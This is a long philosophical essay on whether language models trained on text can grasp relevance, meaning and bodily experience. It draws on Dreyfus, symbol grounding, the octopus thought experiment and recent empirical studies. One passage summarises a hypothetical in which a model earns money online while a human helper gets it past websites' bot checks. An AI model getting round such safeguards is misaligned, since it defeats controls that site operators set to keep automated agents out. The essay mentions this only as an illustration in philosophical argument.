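Some AI researchers came to agree that stored descriptions were the problem. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that used their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Dreyfus considered this an important advance but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features, so what was relevant to them never changed. He had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns the significance of smells. But he concluded that a machine built on such a model could act intelligently in the human world only if it included a detailed model of a human body, with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought there was no chance of anyone building one.

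The first five premises still explain fairly well why programs made from handwritten facts and rules never acquired general common sense. The sixth goes further than the other five support, because this regress, like Ryle's, does not show that the alternative to rules involves a body.

### Relevance without handwritten rules

Nobody writes rules for what a language model should treat as relevant. As the network processes a token, it computes a score for each earlier token, which determines how much that token affects the result. Training sets the numbers used to compute these scores. Because the network doesn't look up rules to do this, the regress never starts. In this respect the network resembles Dreyfus's expert more than his novice. Dreyfus himself welcomed simpler neural networks as a model of how experience can change a response without being stored as separate memories.

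Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 models a small version of the wider frame problem. Each model had to act as a city guide and direct someone to the library. It received ten facts, including mimosa in bloom, an apartment building about to collapse and delays at the station, and had to say which affected the route. Oka then closed a path and added a train journey to a museum, which made the delays relevant. Several commercial models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high over five attempts, while the small open models' scores varied. This is only one scenario, and Oka listed every fact the model had to consider, whereas a helper in the mother's flat would have to notice the bookcase without being told that it might matter.

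A question that circulated in early 2026 tests whether a model notices a requirement that isn't stated. A user wants to have a car cleaned at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured which answer seven models favoured when they had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Six favoured walking on all six wordings of the question, by average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, OpenAI's text-only model GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of 18 correctly.

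The study also compared the car wash with a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Whether to walk or drive to the coffee shop depends on how far away it is, but distance should make no difference for the car wash, because the car has to be there. Every model leaned less towards walking when the destination was a car wash, so the need for the car had some effect. But distance still influenced the answer, which Dreyfus would recognise as a failure to see what matters.

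Other results suggest that the failure has little to do with missing bodily knowledge. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that most leading models of the time failed the question, but that instructions to reason through the situation in set steps raised one model's success rate from 0% to 85%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method succeeded every time in a ten-line prompt but only 0–30% of the time in a 60-line prompt of the kind a business might use. Neither change gave the model any new experience of cars, so it evidently had the necessary knowledge but used it only with some prompts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) separates having the knowledge from using it by also presenting the crucial fact without the task, to check whether a model judges it correctly.

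A follower of Dreyfus can point out that Dreyfus's competent performer reasons in steps, while his expert no longer needs to. That is a fair description of the difference, but the mother benefits equally whether the assistant sees the problem with the sofa at once or after a page of reasoning. She should worry instead about the 60-line prompt, since real requests come with a lot of surrounding detail.

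*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) makes a different reply on behalf of Heidegger's followers. It grants that the networks behind language models appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but objects that they compute relevance without caring about anything. This may well be true, but step 1 also requires showing that a system that does not care will pick out the wrong things. Once the regress is gone, the first argument gives no reason to expect this.

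### The argument about neural networks

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had a second argument that does not depend on rules at all. By the late 1980s, neural networks had come back into fashion, and the brothers regarded this as a vindication of their attack on symbolic AI. But Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), warned that the problem of common sense might return in a new form. Hubert repeated the warning in his 1992 introduction. It is the closest older statement of the question of whether text-trained models will extend human values as people would, and it runs roughly as follows:

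1. An intelligent network must generalise, which means giving the response it has learned for some examples to new cases of the same type.
2. Any set of examples belongs to indefinitely many types.
3. The examples therefore cannot show which generalisation is correct. "Correct" here means the one that people would find reasonable.
4. The network's designer can rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but the network then has only the intelligence that the designer built in for that context, and it will not adapt to others.
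5. Otherwise the network must find the same things similar, and the same outcomes satisfactory, as people do.
6. People agree about these things because they have similar brains, bodies, needs and emotions.
7. So a network will generalise as people do only if it shares enough of these.

Number sequences illustrate the second premise. Asked to continue 2, 4, 8, most people say 16, because they see each number doubling. But the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for the first three places, and 14 for the fourth. For any fourth number, some formula produces it after 2, 4 and 8. Someone who answers 14 has made no mathematical error, but hasn't continued the series as most people would. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about predictions in general in 1954.

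Dreyfus illustrated this claim with a story about the American army, which trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs of the forest alone. The network did well on photographs it had not seen before, but failed on a new set taken later. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows, and by that standard of similarity it had generalised perfectly. Dreyfus cited no source for the story, and it may be a legend, but the argument does not depend on whether it happened.

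Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus concluded that a network which learns for itself would need human needs, desires and emotions, and "a humanlike body with appropriate physical movements, abilities, and vulnerability to injury". In 2002 Hubert Dreyfus described three ways a human body and brain narrow the possible generalisations. The structure of the brain makes some things look alike from the start. The body affects which experiences come early and often, so children learn a great deal about objects within reach and how to grip them. People also group together actions that leave them satisfied. He thought a network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no feelings about failure would classify things so strangely that it would look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

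He did not think that reinforcement learning solved the problem, because a programmer has to supply the rule that assigns the rewards. The rule is obvious for finding the shortest route across a city, but nobody knows how to write one for living among people. People don't need a written rule because they can judge how they are doing from their needs and emotions. He also did not think that human trainers could close the gap completely. For example, when oil-producing countries caused an energy crisis in 1973, even experts might not have known the right answers to use in retraining a network.

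### A body or a record of human judgements

The logical part of this argument applies to language models as much as to the networks of 1988. Trillions of tokens are still a finite set of examples, and indefinitely many generalisations fit them. The one a model learns depends partly on its network's design and how it was trained. No developer can prove from the training text alone that a model will treat a new case as people would.

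But the same is true of a child, who also learns from a finite number of examples. Having similar bodies is only one possible explanation for why people's generalisations agree as much as they do. Another is that people spend years hearing how others classify things and being corrected when they get it wrong. The brothers accepted that culture matters, and wrote of organisms picking up goals from the culture around them. In ordinary human life, people always have both a body and a culture, so their agreement cannot show which of the two is responsible.

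Differences between cultures suggest that having a body is not sufficient to see what matters. Human bodies are much the same everywhere, yet moving a widow's records without asking might seem helpful in one family and outrageous in another. A newcomer has to learn how the family would see it, mostly from what people say and how they react.

Under the fourth and fifth premises, either the designer restricts the network's generalisations or the network must share human nature. This also leaves out a possibility that hardly existed in 1988, which is that a network without a body may learn a human sense of similarity from text, even if the designer has not listed the acceptable generalisations. One of the best-known networks of that period learned to pronounce English from a few pages of text. A language model learns from an enormous record of people sorting, comparing, praising and complaining,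 which is evidence of what they find similar. Preference tuning adds direct judgements of the model's own answers, and these partly replace the reward rule that Dreyfus said nobody could write.

A defender of the Dreyfus argument can reply that the record contains the results of human judgement but not what produced them, so two learners might agree on every recorded case and disagree on the next one. Suppose one model has learned what makes a home dangerous for someone with a weak hip, and another has learned what home-safety guides tend to mention. Both remove the loose rugs, but only the first accounts for what will happen when the mother pulls herself up by the bookcase. Surprising extensions of trained values do not by themselves support this reply, since under the second premise we should expect some from any learner. Stronger evidence would be the pattern that step 5 needs, in which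 text-trained models depart from people most where people feel the similarity, as between a low sofa and a deep bath, which are both hard to get out of.

A person might need a body to learn to think, but not to keep thinking. At the Santa Fe workshop described earlier, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa discussed patients whom certain drugs temporarily paralyse but leave fully conscious and able to think. According to Millhouse and colleagues, a participant added that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move little more than their eyes, have written whole books by blinking. These people learned to think while they could still move, so the cases do not show that a mind could develop without a body. Aizawa distinguished the causes of thinking from thinking itself. If the body matters because of what it taught someone, an AI system might acquire the same abilities in another way.

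Giving a language model a robot to control may not answer the Dreyfus argument either. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) claim in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* that robots driven by current AI models are only "weakly embodied" and inherit some of the problems of symbolic AI. The Dreyfus brothers wanted a body whose needs and injuries shape what the system learns from the beginning, and a robot arm attached to an already trained model does not do that.

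### Shanahan on shared activity

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that language makes sense only as part of human social activity. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that children learn to talk by dealing with other people in a shared world, and that everything adults later say or write builds on this. A language model, by contrast, generates likely continuations of text.

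Shanahan compares two answers to the same question. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he replies that he thinks it is Burundi. Bob understands that Alice is asking him and that his answer will reach her and affect what she believes. After many years together, he also knows her interests and what she has already learned. He can check his answer by looking at a map or arguing with a friend. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Shanahan says BOT has no idea that anyone is asking. He concludes that it does not really have beliefs, because it cannot take part in the human practice of telling true from false.

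This view supports step 1 on different grounds from Dreyfus's. The daughter understands what her mother wants largely because they have lived together, argued, and put up with each other's habits. Their bodies were involved throughout, but so were conversation and correction, and Shanahan's argument does not show how much each contributed.

Shanahan's conclusion was about simple programs like BOT. He distinguished the bare model from the larger system around it, and he did not claim that a system based on a language model could never have beliefs. Many current systems can look things up, act in software, see the results and revise their work when a user objects. They partly meet his demand for standards outside the model against which it can check its words. But they share much less of the mother's life than her daughter does, and they have learned about lives like hers mostly from other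 people's descriptions.

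## Whether words learned only from words have meaning

Shanahan denied that a simple program built on a language model has beliefs. Other critics deny that a language model's words mean anything. If they are right, a model trained on text could not know what the mother needs, because it would never have learned what the words "mother", "sofa" and "safe" are about. Step 3 of the argument would then need no special facts about hips and sofas.

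### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The best-known version of this worry comes from Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, wrote about programs like those of Newell and Simon, which manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for horses or chess pieces, just as they interpret the marks in a book. Harnad asked how the symbols could stand for anything without a person to interpret them.

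Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition she looks up gives her more Chinese characters to look up. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars who decipher ancient scripts do something similar. They succeed because they already speak a language and know the world that the texts describe. He then imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary. He thought this impossible, and he thought that a program made only of symbols was in much the same position.

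His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A person who has seen horses keeps something like copies of the shapes they cast on the eye, which let her tell one horse from another. She also learns which features reliably separate horses from donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes the name for things with those features. Once she has learned some words this way, she can learn many others from definitions, such as "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) extends this idea to the question of how many words a learner must know by some other means before definitions can teach her all the rest.

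The dictionary example allows for learning a great deal from words, as long as some of them are already connected to things. A model trained on text alone has no such starting point, which is why *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes text as ungrounded. But a model that has also learned from captioned photographs has something close to what Harnad asked for, at least for things a camera can record. It can tell a horse from a donkey and name each correctly, but it has no comparable source for the meaning of "stiff" or "sore".

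### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). NLU stands for natural language understanding. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph that earlier visitors left, and they start sending each other messages through an underwater cable.

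A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A, and it notices that some words turn up in similar contexts. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

At first this works, because the castaways have mostly exchanged small talk and the octopus can produce more of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be better. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it recalls that B often praised A's ideas when A wrote about ropes and nails, so it sends similar praise. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller think A has supplied all the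 meaning in the reply.

Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what A is talking about. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception, if A survived the bear. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it A's question.

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

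1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the things speakers use them to get across. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it.
3. The training data of a language model contain expressions only.
4. Nobody can learn how the members of one set relate to the members of another by observing only the first set.
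5. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller represent meaning as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* an intent. The model's training data contains a huge number of *e*'s and no *i*'s. They use a second example to show the effect of this omission. Suppose that developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never show it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair because the training left out what the test requires, and say that this is their point.

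They also argue that children do not learn language from words alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Toddlers learned the name of an object from an adult who was looking at it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

A person's communicative intent covers only part of what she wants done. The daughter who asks for a safe flat doesn't communicate that the kettle should stay where it is, although she would want that too. A model could therefore work out what she meant and still change the flat in ways she doesn't want.

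### What the octopus argument leaves out

Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that photographs, or records of whether a conversation succeeded, could supply some of what is missing. Even the Java code might contain a little of it, they accepted, since programmers often include tests that state what a program should produce from a given input, although they thought a learner would need help to recognise these as tests. So by their own account, the argument does not cover the leading models of 2026, which have learned from captioned images, people's judgements of their answers, and the results of running code.

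The story also combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction was that the octopus would give itself away once A needed help with real objects. This prediction has held up poorly for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) already noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult.

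Bender and Koller reasoned that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But a learner that finds general patterns does not have to memorise them all, just as models write grammatical sentences that nobody has written before. The octopus had also read only two people's small talk, whereas a language model is trained on text about bears, levers, knots and emergencies.

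Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus whose replies are so good that the castaways never notice the switch. Many readers will still feel that its messages are empty. But if a model's answers can be both empty and excellent, their lack of meaning is no reason to expect mistakes. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument about intent depend on the model making a mistake, in this case leaving the low sofa in place. If the model's message gets the sofa raised, the mother can get up from it whether or not the message had meaning.

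### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Some philosophers reject the idea that meaning is always a relation to something outside language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its *conceptual role*, the way the concept relates to other concepts in a person's thinking. For example, someone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and can infer the combined statement from its two parts, seems to know what "and" means without having encountered anything the word refers to. The meaning of "larger" also depends on inferences. If the sofa is larger than the chair and the chair is larger than the stool, the sofa is larger than the stool.

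On this view, a model could acquire meaning from text, because text is full of evidence about how concepts relate. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which researchers can partly measure. In reply to a similar suggestion, Bender and Koller had argued that similarity between words only weakly reflects meaning. But inferences such as those for "larger" involve more than similarity.

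A word's role among other words does seem to leave out part of its meaning. A learner can find out from text that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart sits slightly to the left. But if "left" and "right" were swapped throughout, the pattern would be the same, so the learner can't tell from the pattern alone which side is which. Something has to connect at least one of the words to an actual hand or heart.

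This gap can matter less than one might expect. If the daughter writes that her mother's right arm is the strong one, a text-only assistant can tell the handyman to put the grab rail on the right, and he will put it on the correct side. The daughter and the handyman supply the connection between words and things that the model lacks. They could not do so if nobody had put into words which arm was stronger and the assistant had to find it out from a photograph.

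### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accepted in 2024 that words need a connection to the world, but argued that text already has one. In their example, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano and knows nothing else about him. Gödel proved the theorem, so when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. She must therefore be referring to him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts the example in order to criticise it.

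Lucy can do this because she got the name from people who use it for Peano, and they got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that the words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. People used those words to talk about things, so a model that picks them up may inherit what they refer to. If so, the third premise of the octopus argument is misleading, because the data contain expressions that already have a use, not just bare shapes.

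Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They thought any such intention would have to be very slight, since most speakers could not describe it, and they saw no clear reason why a model couldn't have one.

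Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker's intentions also determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose that Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It turns out to be a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so what she meant must depend on what she had in mind. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing in mind that could settle which meaning applies. It processes numbers that stand for pieces of text, it receives the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind is in question, and it was trained only to predict the next piece of text.

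The point about the numbers holds only where the text enters the network. Earlier words affect how the network processes later ones, so "bat" ends up with different numbers after talk of caves than after talk of cricket, and those numbers affect what the model writes. Hattangadi and Schoubye also object that the same type of network could process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing would mark its data as linguistic. A similar objection would apply to brain cells, which exchange much the same electrical and chemical signals whether those began in the eye or the ear.

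A network that has only received text can have a state that tracks the flying kind of bat, but it is harder to explain what makes that state *about* bats. Hattangadi and Schoubye do not think the usefulness of models depends on the answer. They consider the models' outputs meaningless, but accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them.

### Five kinds of grounding

People who argue about whether models are "grounded" often have different connections in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five, which the word "sofa" can illustrate:

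| Kind of grounding | What it connects with the word "sofa" |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Actual sofas |
| Sensorimotor | A person's inner record of seeing sofas and sinking into them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cushion" and "furniture" |
| Communicative | What two speakers both take the word to pick out, such as the low one by the window |
| Epistemic | A store of information, such as a furniture catalogue |

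The communicative kind concerns *common ground*, the knowledge that two people share, know they share, and rely on when they talk to each other. A model might have any of these connections without the others. For example, it could refer to sofas in general without knowing which one the daughter means.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, links one inner representation to another. An inner picture of a sofa also needs something that makes it a picture of a sofa, so adding the picture does not by itself connect the word "sofa" to actual sofas.

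The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, taken from theories about how animals' brains represent things. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a text-trained model could meet both. People write about sofas partly because of what sofas are like, so the text carries information about them indirectly, which is also how most people know about quarks and ancient cities. Later training rewards accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world, so this training selects internal states because they carry information about the world.

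They suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game developed internal states that tracked the positions on the board and affected its predictions.

If this account is right, a system can refer to things without having a body or seeing images. Having a body or seeing images does not guarantee reference either. A model that receives pixels may learn only patterns among pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not change what the model's states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière think newer robot models are a more interesting case, because their training links what the robot perceives, what it does and whether it succeeds.

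In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is also easy to satisfy. A thermometer arguably meets both conditions, since its reading carries information about temperature and its maker designed it to do so. They accept something close to this, because they do not claim that a system with grounded states understands anything or has a mind.

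The condition about selection raises a problem more directly related to intent. Human reviewers reward answers that *seem* accurate or helpful to them, so training may select states that track what reviewers approve of. What they approve of differs little from what is accurate when the question is the height of a doorway, but it may differ more from what an elderly woman wants in her own home, since no reviewer has met her. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that models' representations have content that does not match human concepts. A model's word "safe" might then refer to something real but slightly different from what the woman's daughter means by it.

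### Grounding without a body

Another reply to the argument is that thinking does not depend on the senses. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything but can still think, for instance about mathematics or its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think. But a pure thinker might still have a poor grasp of what it is like to sit down heavily on a sore hip, so the possibility of such beings does little to support a model's judgement about chairs.

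In January 2026, two researchers at the University of Southern California proposed a middle position. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on a reality outside the symbols. By embodiment they mean being present in physical space. They leave open whether text alone can provide grounding. Their argument is as follows:

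1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. Ma and Narayanan arrive at these four properties by comparing five published definitions of intelligence.
2. Prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
3. The other three properties do need it. To have a goal, an agent must rank some states above others, and symbols by themselves have no ranking. To understand causes, it must act and see consistent results. To learn from experience, it must find out which results were good.
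4. A digital environment can provide all of this. Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error, for example, and human ratings tell language models which answers are better.
5. So intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

For example, they describe a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money online. It writes code, sells small programs and data processing, compares what each activity brings in, and does more of what pays. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the model past the checks websites use to keep bots out.

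The argument gives good reason to think that some intelligent agents could do without a body. It is fair for the agent to borrow a human helper's body, because the assistant in the flat would work through a handyman in the same way.

However, grounding in one environment does not carry over to every other. An agent that deletes a file and then gets an error message has learned something about files from the files themselves, but that experience does not connect the word "hip" to a hip. The conclusion that a digital agent can be grounded therefore does not show that it is grounded in what the mother's safety depends on.

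Ma and Narayanan also claim that a program which only manipulates symbols, without interacting with anything, could not generalise beyond its training. If true, this would support step 4 of the argument about intent. They support the claim with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. But Searle stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He meant the example to show that a system can perform this well without understanding, so it cannot also show that performance will break down in new cases.

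Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence also matters, because it treats emotion and physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects and bodies behave, as human properties rather than requirements for intelligence. An agent could therefore be intelligent by their standard and still be very bad at arranging a flat. They argue that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that bodily experience may be the only practical way. This concession helps a defender of step 3 more than the octopus example does, because it concerns what a system can learn to do. But they offer no measurements to support it, and experiments would have to show whether today's data are enough.

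### Referring to pain and judging what someone wants

People who know what "pain" and "home" mean still often misjudge one another. A healthy son may tell his mother that the sofa will be fine because it is soft, and a conscientious nurse may clear away magazines that the mother had been saving. Both have bodies and use words that refer to the right things. A model could make either mistake even if its word "pain" did refer to pain.

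Conversely, a model's words could lack meaning and still be what someone needs. Suppose the assistant writes to the handyman, "Raise the sofa by ten centimetres and don't move the bookcase until she has something else to hold." Hattangadi and Schoubye could hold that the message is, strictly speaking, meaningless and still agree that it is exactly what the mother needed. Whether a model trained on text will write that message or a worse one depends on how much information about bodies people's writing contains, and how much of it training can extract.

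## How much bodily experience can be learned from text

People write about their bodies constantly, often while writing about something else. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, explain that a learner can profit from this because patterns of words come to reflect patterns of life. For example, people often go to the beach in summer, so they often mention the beach and summer together. But people seldom write down what is obvious to anyone with eyes and hands, which researchers call reporting bias. Step 3 of the argument denies that text can yield an adequate substitute for bodily know-how. Whether it can depends partly on how much information about bodies gets into writing and how much of that a model recovers, some of which researchers can measure.

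### A shirt, a towel and a pair of glasses

The oldest of these tests concerns affordances. In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios about using an object for a purpose. In one, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and needs to get dry. Depending on the version, he dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. Readers can tell at once that the shirt would work and the glasses would not, though hardly any have read about either. The psychologists chose the objects so that a language program of the time, which judged words by the other words they appear with, scored the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People rated the version with the shirt as far more sensible. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that readers draw on something that word patterns lack.

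Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same scenarios to three neural networks and measured the probability each network assigned to each object. BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small models, gave the glasses no lower a probability than the shirt. GPT-3, which was much larger and trained on far more text, did give the glasses a lower probability. In ratings collected from 123 students, whether the object could do the job explained 34% of the variation, while GPT-3's best measure explained 13%. Jones and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 captured about a third of the effect that affordances have on people.

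In 2023 Glenberg and Cameron Jones described some of GPT-3's mistakes in The Conversation, where academics write for the public. GPT-3 ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning the coals of a barbecue, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun above a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. GPT-4 got all three right, perhaps because it was larger or had been trained on images or on similar questions. Glenberg and Jones then found a new question that it got wrong. It ranked a cup with the bottom cut off above a light bulb with the bottom cut off for holding water, although the bulb, turned over, makes a small glass bowl.

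Glenberg and Jones still held that no model would understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses and purposes. Their examples are weaker evidence of a fixed limit on performance, since GPT-4 passed the items that GPT-3 had failed. The old scenarios had been in print for more than twenty years and may have been in a model's training text, so researchers have to keep inventing new ones. The car-wash question is a newer test of this kind, and answering it requires knowing what a car wash can do for somebody who arrives on foot.

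### Rating thousands of words

Eighteen scenarios cover very little of what bodies do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers much more, using two large surveys in which people had rated words. In the first, 829 people rated words on qualities that involve no particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is. In the second, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For example, a rater might judge how much she experiences a flower by smelling it and how much by moving her torso.

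The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini these questions about the 4,442 words that both surveys cover. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. Across the four models and the seven qualities outside the senses and movement, there was no evidence in 16 of 28 comparisons that the model did worse than another person would. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

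The two GPT models are now old, as Xu, Peng and colleagues collected their answers in May and June 2023. All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5, so a single generation made a large difference. For sight, touch and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with one another.

The models were also asked a different question from the people. People rated how strongly they themselves experience something. When the models were asked the same, they kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how strongly human beings experience it. This difference is not a serious problem here, because the assistant preparing the flat also has to judge somebody else's experience.

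Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did worst on movement. People may describe movement less often than they describe how things look, which would leave less for a model to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. The first explanation suggests that developers could improve the models by collecting more descriptions. The second is closer to step 2 of the argument, according to which descriptions are the wrong kind of material to learn from. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

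A more recent study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026), gives a better picture of what models can do when asked directly. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, emotion, morality and one's own movement. The study then correlated these ratings with people's. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

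The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average of 0.76. Two groups of people would reach about 0.89 according to the study's main text, but 0.78 according to its appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best models rate words almost as people do. On the five sensory dimensions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.87, and larger models did much better than smaller ones. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion. On movement, Opus reached only 0.39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.12, and larger models were not reliably better.

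The weakness on movement that appeared in 2023 was still there in 2026, while the weakness on the senses had largely gone. This gives step 3 only weak support. Getting up from a sofa is a movement, but the result comes from a single question about how strongly people relate a noun to movement. A model could misjudge that and still know which way a person leans when she stands.

### What text alone supplies

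Many of these models had also learned from images or from people's judgements of their answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of text by studying base models, which had only learned to predict the next token. The main model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3. The researchers gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal state just before it produced a word such as "moon". When the prompt included 24 worked examples, the model gave the right word 89% of the time.

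The researchers then used these internal states to predict how people rate things on features such as the speed or size of animals. The predictions correlated with people's ratings above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature. The median correlation was 0.82, compared with a consistency of about 0.95 for people's own ratings. The internal states also helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the same objects. A network that has only read about cheetahs can therefore place them fairly accurately among other animals.

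Another test used choices people had made when asked to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model's internal states predicted 52% of these choices, compared with 33% for guessing and a maximum of about 68% set by differences between people. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture, properties that people blind from birth also tend to learn about indirectly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that text may convey such properties inefficiently or not at all. Their results mostly concern visible properties of objects and do not measure knowledge of how a sore joint affects someone's balance.

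If the information is in the network, a little training might bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* At first, the model's ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings. The researchers trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its score on a measure of how similarly the model and people arrange words by their bodily associations rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before the training, for example, it rated "shouter" nearly the same on every sense and action. Afterwards, its ratings peaked for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people's do.

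The model received only numerical ratings, with no new sensory input. Since the test words were not among those it had trained on, it must have used what it had already learned about shouting to rate them. The experiment therefore suggests that much of the gap came from how the model used what it had learned. A defender of step 3 could answer that the ratings came from people with bodies, and that the model depended on their sense of what counts as a strong experience. That is true, but ratings for a few thousand words can be enough to close much of the gap.

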